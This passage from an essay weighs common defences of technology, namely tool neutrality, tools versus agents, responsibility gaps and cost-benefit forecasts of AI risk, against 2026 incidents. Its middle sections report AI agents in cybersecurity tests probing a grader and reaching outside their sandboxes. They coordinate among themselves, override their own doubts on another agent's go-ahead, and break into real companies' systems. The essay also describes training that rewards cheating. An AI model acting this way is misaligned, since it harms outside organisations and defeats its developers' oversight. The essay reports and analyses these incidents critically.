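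The gap between what people put in and what they intend is wider in a modern AI model, because nobody writes a list of features for it. Developers choose the data, the model's general structure and a way of scoring its output. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, the model weights, to raise the scores, and nobody can go through those numbers as Samuel went through his.

Suppose a training task has no honest solution. An agent that admits this scores 0. An agent that tries to cheat succeeds one time in ten, and scores 1 when it does. Cheating therefore scores 0.1 on average and honesty scores 0, so training makes cheating more likely, even though none of the code refers to cheating. If the developer awards 0.3 for correctly reporting that the task is impossible, training favours the honest report instead. Real training is more complicated, but OpenAI now says it is expanding its use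 of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

A defender of Samuel can point out that the developer chose the scores in both versions. That is a good reason to hold the developer responsible, but saying that the developer is responsible is different from Samuel's claim, because a developer can be responsible for a result nobody intended.

### Machines without wants

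The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a modern version of Samuel's reply in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Animals have drives because evolution made them compete to survive, but a machine has no such history, so in his view it has no wants and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

The reply that AI agents have no wants is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must also be ambitious. It is a weaker answer to the charge that AI agents are dangerous, because things without wants, such as avalanches, can be dangerous too. The danger depends on how an agent behaves when something blocks its task, and on whether it then takes steps that nobody chose for it. People can observe this without settling whether the agent has an inner life.

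The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a "normal" technology can still have enormous effects. They treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Engineers already know how to restrict a system's permissions, monitor what it does and build in fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a badly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth deploying.

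Before proposing that AI is a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of an AI model on its own. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so protection has to come largely from the surrounding systems, such as spam filters. They later explained that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. In a joint essay with members of the *AI 2027* team, which had forecast very rapid AI progress, they agreed that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

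Their position is more demanding than the slogan that fault lies with the user. If safety depends on permissions and monitoring, whoever sets those up has a lot of work to do before anybody types a request. The same model should also be much less dangerous in a well-designed setting than in a bad one, which evidence can help confirm or refute.

### Tools that only advise

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an essay criticising the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought its researchers had neglected the possibility of building AI as a tool, like Google Maps. A tool in his sense works out which action would best achieve some aim and explains the result along with the alternatives, leaving a person to decide whether to act. A driver who dislikes the route on Google Maps, for example, can ignore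 it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action itself.

If companies had built only advisory tools like this, the neutrality reply would be much stronger, because a person would have read and followed the advice before each harmful act. The advice could still be bad or deceptive, and a tired user might approve whatever appeared on the screen, but that user would at least have had the chance to refuse.

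The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents, partly because agents are faster. Suppose a job has 60 steps that each take a machine one minute. An agent finishes in an hour. If a person spends five minutes checking each step, the job takes six hours, and a rival who skips the checks can do six jobs in that time. Gwern also argued that learning to act makes a system more intelligent, since it can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. So even a company that wanted only good advice would have a reason to build an agent.

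By 2026 the industry had moved a long way in the direction he described. OpenAI trains and deploys systems in which several agents work together on a task, and it uses coding agents internally. For the July tests it launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigators later found that some of these had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly ten a minute. No employee could have approved each one. OpenAI now says that its safeguards have to work at the speed of the agents.

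This supports Gwern's forecast about what companies would do. It doesn't show that Karnofsky's proposal was unsafe or that tools would have been useless, and it is weak evidence of what would have happened if a law had required approval for risky steps. Competition can push every company towards agents even if most would prefer a slower market, as it pushed the captains in Morrow's fishery. The choice isn't mainly the customer's either. By the time somebody switches on an agent, its maker has decided how to train it and whether it will ask before it acts.

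### The test that reached Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case for testing these arguments. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It gave them ExploitGym, a collection of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

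OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, and nobody asked them to contact one another, reach the internet or attack another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

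OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents soon found a way to produce the secret strings without solving anything, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated grader would also check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this grader. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the agents had got the strings.

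Samuel might reply that all of this derives from the instruction to pass the test, and he would be right about much of it. But some agents stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access and information for the group. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the result. It would be a stretch to call this OpenAI's intention, even a subsidiary one.

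The agents' reasoning also shows that many of them noticed the problem. One noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised but continued because of the goal. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A third then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the second agent took as permission. Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical, but once the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

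This evidence has limits. A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drove its behaviour. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, concentrated on one week and didn't check OpenAI's separate account. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, although METR took no payment for the work. But the two accounts agree on the main facts of who set the task and what the agents did without instructions.

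### Misconfigurations and missed warnings

People made many mistakes before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts much of this. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they fixed only part of the problem, and the tests resumed.

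The tests were also at fault. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 percent). These made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress says that researchers essentially triggered the incident by setting about 200 impossible tasks.

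The finding that best supports Narayanan and Kapoor came from a later experiment, in which OpenAI gave a model the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The monitoring programs that OpenAI already used elsewhere were not running on these tests either. The setting clearly mattered a great deal, as their account predicts.

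But the trigger doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Suppose an examiner sets a question with no answer and a student burgles his office to see the marking scheme. The examiner should have checked the question, but the burglary also depends on the student, since most students would have left the question blank. OpenAI traces the agents' persistence partly to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent, and training reinforced them. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the later behaviour.

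Anthropic's cases are better for the defence, at least at first. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. The models had orders to break into something, and at first they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, roughly as Andreessen would have expected.

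Human error explains how the models reached real systems, but it explains less well what they did when they saw signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

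Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, and a defender may fairly say so. How reassuring it is depends on how many runs there are. If each run carried that risk independently, 10,000 more would produce at least one break-in with a probability of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.35.$$

The runs weren't really independent, since four of the six came from a single scenario, so this is only a rough guide.

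Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The company also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a report that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog.

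The contractor Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about test environments, and Irregular's habits may account for much of the pattern. In a letter on Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfiguration as an excuse and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Demanding that people take more care in this way makes sense only if the models are dangerous when people are careless.

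### Blame and the source of the danger

Meta's explanation combines the question of who left the connection open with the question of why a stranger's system was broken into. Irregular, the tester, is to blame for the open connection, but the break-in also required a model able and inclined to carry it out. If Irregular had left the same connection open on a computer running a spreadsheet, there would have been no break-in for Meta to disclose.

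The English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) had the same structure. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts beneath the site but didn't seal them properly, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords made the mill owner pay, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. His liability depended on the water being dangerous, so it could hardly be evidence that the water was harmless.

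People who give the neutrality reply often infer that a technology was not dangerous because a person was at fault. This inference fails for AI agents, as it does for reservoirs, because a developer can be entirely to blame for a danger that lies in the system it built. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents by asking what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. OpenAI would still need to answer those questions about its system even if all its managers had resigned.

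Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The researchers were testing a model for dangerous abilities, which is about as responsible a purpose as a developer can have. Someone who thinks tools are neutral can still count the researchers' carelessness as misuse, but nobody chose to misuse the agents, so the claim that the technology is dangerous in itself still stands.

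A better defence is that these models were defective. A car with bad brakes doesn't show that cars in themselves are dangerous, and OpenAI may yet train agents that stop without doing harm when they can't complete a task. The agents that refused to join the attack and the Claude model that stopped are some evidence that this is possible. But models from four companies have now done similar things, and METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major developers. The cause may be a shared fault in how companies currently train agents, which better methods could remove. The evidence therefore supports the charge that AI agents as companies built them in 2026 are dangerous in themselves, but it doesn't settle whether agents built differently would be.

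The defender might also say that all this happened in laboratories, with the usual protections switched off. The hundredfold reduction suggests that this is a large difference. Yet the people harmed were outside the laboratories and had not agreed to any of this. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, sees the same ingredients in ordinary use. A worm is a program that spreads itself from one machine to the next, and Green argues that personal agents run by different people have what a worm needs if they can all read and write to shared documents, email or WhatsApp. He is describing a possibility, and nobody in these cases reported such a worm.

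### The responsibility gap

The student who burgles the examiner's office is clearly to blame, but an AI agent that does the equivalent is not a plausible target for blame, and its makers may not have foreseen what it would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that, for this reason, learning machines would create a responsibility gap.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
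2. With some learning machines, neither the maker nor the operator can do this.
3. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias thought that such gaps in responsibility threatened both the moral framework of society and the basis of legal liability. They would also weaken the neutrality reply, which implies that somebody is always at fault. Its defenders therefore have a reason to deny that the gaps exist. Critics of AI don't need to insist that they do, because the danger is the same whether or not someone is to blame.

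The Hugging Face incident is probably not a clear example. No one at OpenAI could have predicted the particular attack. Even Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she began the investigation expecting a few separate escapes and underestimated how large and coordinated the attack had been. But blame for carelessness usually requires only that someone could foresee the kind of harm, and an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier. Each published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee, so a company whose agents do something similar in 2027 will find it hard to claim that it was surprised.

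Blame may be harder to assign when many people each contributed a little. At OpenAI, some employees trained the model, others chose the exercises, and others handled the warnings. Outside the company, somebody had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Each of them can say, with some justification, that what the others did was decisive. The same difficulty arises in hospitals and banks, so it isn't unique to AI.

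In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) uses a broader version of that point against Matthias. Gogoshin accepts that AI systems cannot be morally responsible and that gaps arise where people use them, but denies that the gaps are unique to AI or caused by it. Philosophers have long doubted whether anybody deserves blame in the deepest sense, and there is evidence that blaming people often does harm. On this view, holding people responsible matters because it encourages them to behave well and to take responsibility for what happens, neither of which requires finding someone who deserves to suffer.

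Anthropic's response fits this description. Although Irregular had a part in the mistake, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. But a company can decline to take responsibility, and one that fears lawsuits has reason to. Gogoshin's argument also depends on doubts about blame that many readers will not share. Someone who thinks people sometimes deserve blame can still regard it as a loss when nobody deserves blame for a serious harm.

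The philosopher Maximilian Kiener divides the problem more practically. He discusses a case in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Her mother stepped in, and the girl was unhurt. Kiener wants people to settle in advance who must explain such an event, when they should be blamed for it, and who pays if somebody gets hurt. A company can owe an explanation without deserving punishment, and it can owe money for harm it neither intended nor could have predicted. OpenAI has published a long explanation of what its agents did. It could also pay for the repairs at Hugging Face before anyone has decided which OpenAI employees, if any, deserve the blame.

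## Whether the benefits make up for the harms

The balance reply says that the benefits of technology in general, or at least of the technology in dispute, outweigh the harms. Some people who give it say only that every technology has both benefits and harms. Others argue that technologies have turned out well on the whole in the past. Economists and philosophers tend to forecast that a new technology will have positive expected value, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. These claims need different evidence, and the forecast needs the most.

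### Two sides to everything

People who say that technology has two sides often cite Kranzberg's first law, that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, meant more specifically that inventions often have effects far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same invention can have quite different results in different places.

His best example is the insecticide DDT. It raised harvests and killed pests that carry disease, but it also threatened birds, fish and eventually people. Western industrial countries banned it because they could afford slightly more expensive substitutes, but India kept using it. According to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg cites, DDT cut malaria cases in India from 100 million to 15,000 a year during the 1950s and 1960s, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500 a year.

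Both decisions may have been right, but officials could not have reached either one just by knowing that DDT has both benefits and harms. They had to know how large each was in their own country. Asbestos also has a benefit, since it is an excellent insulator, but that does not justify using it in a school.

The remark is still a fair answer to someone who lists only harms. If a campaigner calls for a worldwide ban on DDT and mentions only the harm to birds, it is reasonable to point out that DDT also helps control malaria. It is equally fair to raise the harm to birds with a manufacturer who talks only about malaria control.

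Kranzberg's first law also makes it harder to say that a technology has a single balance of benefits and harms. An essay in Technology's Stories points out that Kranzberg wrote about technology, not artefacts, and that his sixth law describes technology as a very human activity. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* adds that he never fully specified what decides whether a technology helps or harms, and suggests that good institutions are central. If so, a technology's benefits may exceed its harms partly because people complained about the harms and governments acted. It would then be odd to use that outcome as a reason to ignore the next complaint.

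### What goes into the sum

Anyone who says that benefits exceed harms has to add them up, at least roughly, in a common unit. For risks of death, economists use money. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job that carries an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) uses a value of about that size for a 40-year-old American. The method works for small risks that people take knowingly. It doesn't show that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million, and it gives no price for the birds that DDT killed. An official could ask taxpayers what they would pay to save the birds, but their answers would depend on how rich they were.

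Total benefits can also exceed total harms when one group gains and another loses. Kranzberg describes how some American factories, required to stop their smoke from falling on nearby towns, built chimneys hundreds of feet high. The towns had cleaner air, but the sulphur dioxide combined with water vapour and fell as acid rain, which polluted lakes and killed forests hundreds of miles away. Economists often answer that the winners gained enough to compensate the losers. That is a good argument for making the winners pay, but if they don't, the owner of a dead forest has little reason to care that the total went up.

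When a technology's harms come before its benefits, the people harmed may not live to see the benefits. Kranzberg reports that, according to some economic historians, early factory workers lived badly but industrialisation raised workers' living standards in the long run. He adds that this was small comfort to people who suffered in the short run. Suppose that factories make a worker's life worse by 5 units a year for 40 years, and then better by 10 units a year for 60 years. The total over the century is −200 + 600 = 400 units. But a woman who enters the mill in the first year and dies in the thirtieth has a total of −150, because she dies before conditions improve.

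The total also depends on how much weight we give the future. Economists often discount later benefits, so that 103 units next year count the same as 100 now. At this 3 percent rate, the 40 bad years come to about −116 and the 60 good years to about 85. The total is then about −31, even though the factories' effects in each year are the same as before.

A defender of the factories can reply that these sums use the wrong baseline, because mill workers might have been worse off without the mill. Kranzberg cites the historian Fernand Braudel, who thought that conditions on the medieval manor were even worse. That is relevant, but the mill workers of 1800 had not come from a medieval manor. The right comparison is with the lives they would otherwise have led, which are much harder to establish.

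Finally, adding up benefits and harms assumes that a later gain can cancel a loss, as a refund cancels an overpayment. But a child whose brain was damaged by lead in petrol can't get the lost ability back, and the later bans on leaded petrol did nothing for adults who had breathed the fumes as children.

Still, the countries that banned leaded petrol learned from their mistake. Most recoveries from the harms of technology have depended on people surviving to correct them.

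### The record so far

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that the cumulative effect of invention on the human condition has so far been overwhelmingly positive. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and in the last two centuries income per person, living standards and life expectancy have risen. Jones notes that income per person in the United States has grown about eighteenfold since 1870.

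It would be hard to argue that all this happened in spite of technology, but the effects of particular inventions are more open to dispute. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, write that many inventions were a mix of good and bad whose net effect is difficult to estimate. An average benefit may also hide harm to particular groups. Bostrom says that the ships and weapons that took Europeans across the oceans could count as a civilisation-destroying technology for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

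Even a record without such cases would not show that the next invention is safe. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball because it has been lucky, not careful.

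His main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, since he would have had to explain it to other physicists to persuade them not to publish. Soon any able student could have destroyed a city. Bombs are difficult to build because of physics, not because any government chose to make them so, and physicists learned this only by investigating.

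Such a bomb would do harm only when somebody set it off, so a defender of the neutrality reply could still blame the user. But that would be little help, because if one person in 100 million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the consequences, there would be about 80 such people in a world of 8 billion.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

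- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to solve problems that need every country to cooperate.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

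The small risks of single inventions can add up to a large one. If each draw from the urn carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over 100 draws is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Someone who looked at each invention separately might approve all 100 and never take a risk above 1 percent.

The natural reply is that people have already made far more than 100 inventions and are still here, so the risk must be much smaller. Survival would be good evidence for an observer on another planet. Suppose she at first thinks it equally likely that invention is perfectly safe and that each major invention carries a 1 percent risk of ruin. A safe Earth would certainly survive 100 inventions, and a risky one would have a 37 percent chance of surviving them. After seeing Earth survive, she should lower her probability that Earth is risky from 50 percent to 0.37/1.37, or about 27 percent.

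People on Earth are in a different position, because if an invention had destroyed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Any civilisation that looks back on its own history will find that no invention has yet wiped it out, even if it took terrible risks. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may lower their estimate of the danger as the distant observer does. Even if they may, a good record only makes ruin less likely and can't rule it out. It also provides little evidence about an invention that is unlike the earlier ones.

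The defender can look for better evidence than the fact that we have survived. Near misses leave witnesses, so historians can study how often a technology almost caused a catastrophe and what prevented it. If they found hardly any near misses over a long period, that would be a good reason for confidence. The record of the atomic age is not very reassuring. Bostrom writes that at the peak of the Cold War, 70,000 warheads were ready for use at a moment's notice.

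A stronger objection is that inventors don't draw blindly. Biologists can often tell that an experiment is dangerous before they do it, and governments have kept plutonium scarce. Bostrom accepts that targeted measures help. He suggests, for example, that a few closely watched companies should make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine for it. But for the worst cases, he thinks only constant worldwide surveillance would give general protection. Such surveillance might itself be a disaster under a bad government, so anyone weighing the benefits of technology against its harms has to count the harm of the protection too.

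### Whether defence keeps up with attack

Some people expect AI to help protect us from the dangers it creates. They say that a criminal may use AI to design a virus, but doctors will use it to design a vaccine. If a dangerous technology always helped defenders at least as much as attackers, it would tend to provide the means to counter its own harms.

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues from history that new technology seldom shifts the balance between attack and defence. Part of the evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict over the centuries. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the absence of a long-run trend hints at some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The objection seems right, because two countries that can easily destroy each other may avoid war for that reason, and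 few people would then die even though attack has an enormous advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides get better at the same rate, attackers often benefit first and defenders later. For example, a general who can fortify only half his border has wasted much of his effort, because the enemy will go through the gap. If both armies double in size, he can fortify the whole border and close the gap.

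They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. An attacker wants to find flaws that the defender has missed, and the defender wants to find them first and repair them. Let a program contain $N$ flaws. In their simplest model, an attacker who puts in effort $A$ finds $A$ of them, a defender who puts in effort $D$ finds $D$, and neither can find more than $N$. If the two search independently, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is on average

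$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N - D}{N}.$$

With 10 flaws and equal effort, the attacker has on average 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, and 2.5 when each finds five. The number then falls, to 0.9 when each side finds nine and to zero when the defender finds all ten. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side finds five flaws, and help defenders after that.

The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar AI tools, they might find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. But the defender might never reach the point where more searching favours defence if programmers added new flaws faster than anyone could find them. For these reasons, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They expect it to favour defence decisively if defenders can eventually find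 most of the flaws in their systems and keep ahead of new ones.

Results from 2026 suggest that the tools have become very good, but don't show which half of the curve they have reached. By the time of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises at least once. But the exercises don't measure whether the tools can find nearly all flaws, which a defender has to do because an attacker needs only one. Defenders also need to do more than repair programs, since a perfect search for software flaws would not have hidden the exposed Hugging Face credentials.

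An average is also a poor guide when an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has a 90 percent chance of knowing the one that the defender missed. Insurance and backups can get a bank through such an attack, but a city can't survive the nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines being made from glass and a battery, and he thinks there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons. So AI might well make ordinary crime harder and still make the worst attacks easier.

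### When a gamble is worth taking

A forecast of expected value is the most careful version of the balance reply, because it puts the chance of disaster into the sum. Let $B$ be the benefit if things go well, $L$ the loss if they go badly, and $p$ the probability that they go badly. The gamble has a positive expected value if $(1-p)B - pL > 0$, which means that

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

The break-even probability is the chance of loss at which the expected benefit equals the expected loss. If the benefit and the loss are the same size, it is 50 percent. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, it is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

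The formula shows why a gamble can be sensible early on and foolish later. Suppose that each invention has a 99 percent chance of adding 1 unit of welfare and a 1 percent chance of destroying everything people have built up. The possible loss grows as they build up more, but the possible gain stays at 1 unit, so they should go ahead while they have less than 99 units and stop when they have more.

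Jones applies a similar idea to AI. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run the AI. If humanity survives, people keep the higher consumption forever.

The planner needs to know what a year of life is worth. Jones puts it at about $250,000 for an American today, which is about six times annual consumption per person of about $40,000. Another year of AI then gains 10 percent of a year's consumption, while a 1 percent risk of losing six years' consumption is an expected loss of 6 percent, so the AI is worth running. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

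As people get richer they have more to lose, so the value of a year of life rises compared with consumption. The planner should stop when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, the planner stops when $v$ has risen from 6 to 10.

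How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. In that case the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies is about one in three. If $\gamma$ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If $\gamma$ is 3, the total risk is 2 percent.

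The results for $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$ differ so much because extra consumption adds little to welfare when $\gamma$ is 2. Welfare in Jones's model is then $7 - 1/c$, where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's. Welfare today is 6. Doubling everyone's consumption raises it to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Somebody who already has food, a warm house and a car gains little from more cars, but still loses everything by dying. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 6, the break-even probability is 1/7, or 14 percent, even for infinite wealth.

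In Jones's fuller model, the risk comes only once, when people first use the AI, and people would get richer even without AI. This halves the benefit of infinite wealth when $\gamma$ is 2, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 14 percent to 7 percent. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are then as follows.

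| Value of $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For someone with a $\gamma$ of 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite wealth does. Unlike a second car, a second century of life isn't worth less than the first in this model merely because it comes second. Jones also gives a simpler case, with no discounting of the future, in which a technology would double everyone's lifespan. The possible benefit then equals the possible loss, so a planner who maximises total welfare would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction.

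Many people will find that conclusion absurd. It depends partly on Jones's assumption that the death of a tenth of the population is equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everybody dies, because each person's risk is the same. He notes that many people don't think these are equally bad, and that their view could lead to lower limits. If a tenth of the population dies, the survivors can mourn, rebuild and have children. His planner also gives everyone the same gains and the same risk, but a real developer may collect a large share of the profits while other people bear nearly all of the danger.

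Jones calls his two values for the yearly risk "completely made up" and doesn't claim to have settled whether to build AI. In his results, doubling the yearly risk can change the best policy from 40 years of use to none, so the answer depends heavily on numbers nobody knows.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first, which he acknowledges is an important omission. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay by Tom Houlden, extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 a note on the essay reported an error in the code, which had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. After the code was corrected, pausing was best in some further cases. Jones has since worked on how much to spend on reducing the risk, the title question of a 2025 paper he lists in the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

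### The deaths that delay allows

Weighing a technology's benefits only against the harms of using it leaves out the people who die waiting for it. Bostrom (2026) centres his case on these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He hopes that superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than people, could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. About 62 million people die every year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

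His simplest calculation assumes that the average person now has 40 years left. If nobody aged and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy if $(1-p) \times 1{,}400 > 40$, where $p$ is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds if $p$ is below 97 percent.

That number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would put the limit at 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The limit would be lower still for a young person who expects to live 60 more years anyway. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, although people could wait until the technology is safer.

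Bostrom then considers delaying the launch. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die each year. Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk, so a person has an 80 percent chance of living to enjoy the results. After a year's wait, that chance is 97.5 percent multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting therefore improves a person's odds only if the year's work brings the risk below about 18 percent. A drop to 10 percent would clearly make the wait worthwhile, but if the risk fell only to 19 percent, more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save.

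In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. He also adds safety tests to the model, which can expose a terrible system but can't distinguish a fairly safe one from a somewhat dangerous one. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, so it would pass three in a row about half the time. A system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe would pass all three less than 1 percent of the time.

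Bostrom tries several assumptions that make people more cautious. A patient may value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, or refuse a coin toss between doubling her remaining life and dying at once. Both preferences lengthen the best delay before superintelligence when the only gain is a longer life. If life afterwards would also be much better than life now, valuing the near future more can shorten the delay instead. Medical progress could lengthen the best delay much more. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that an ageing treatment would soon arrive without superintelligence.

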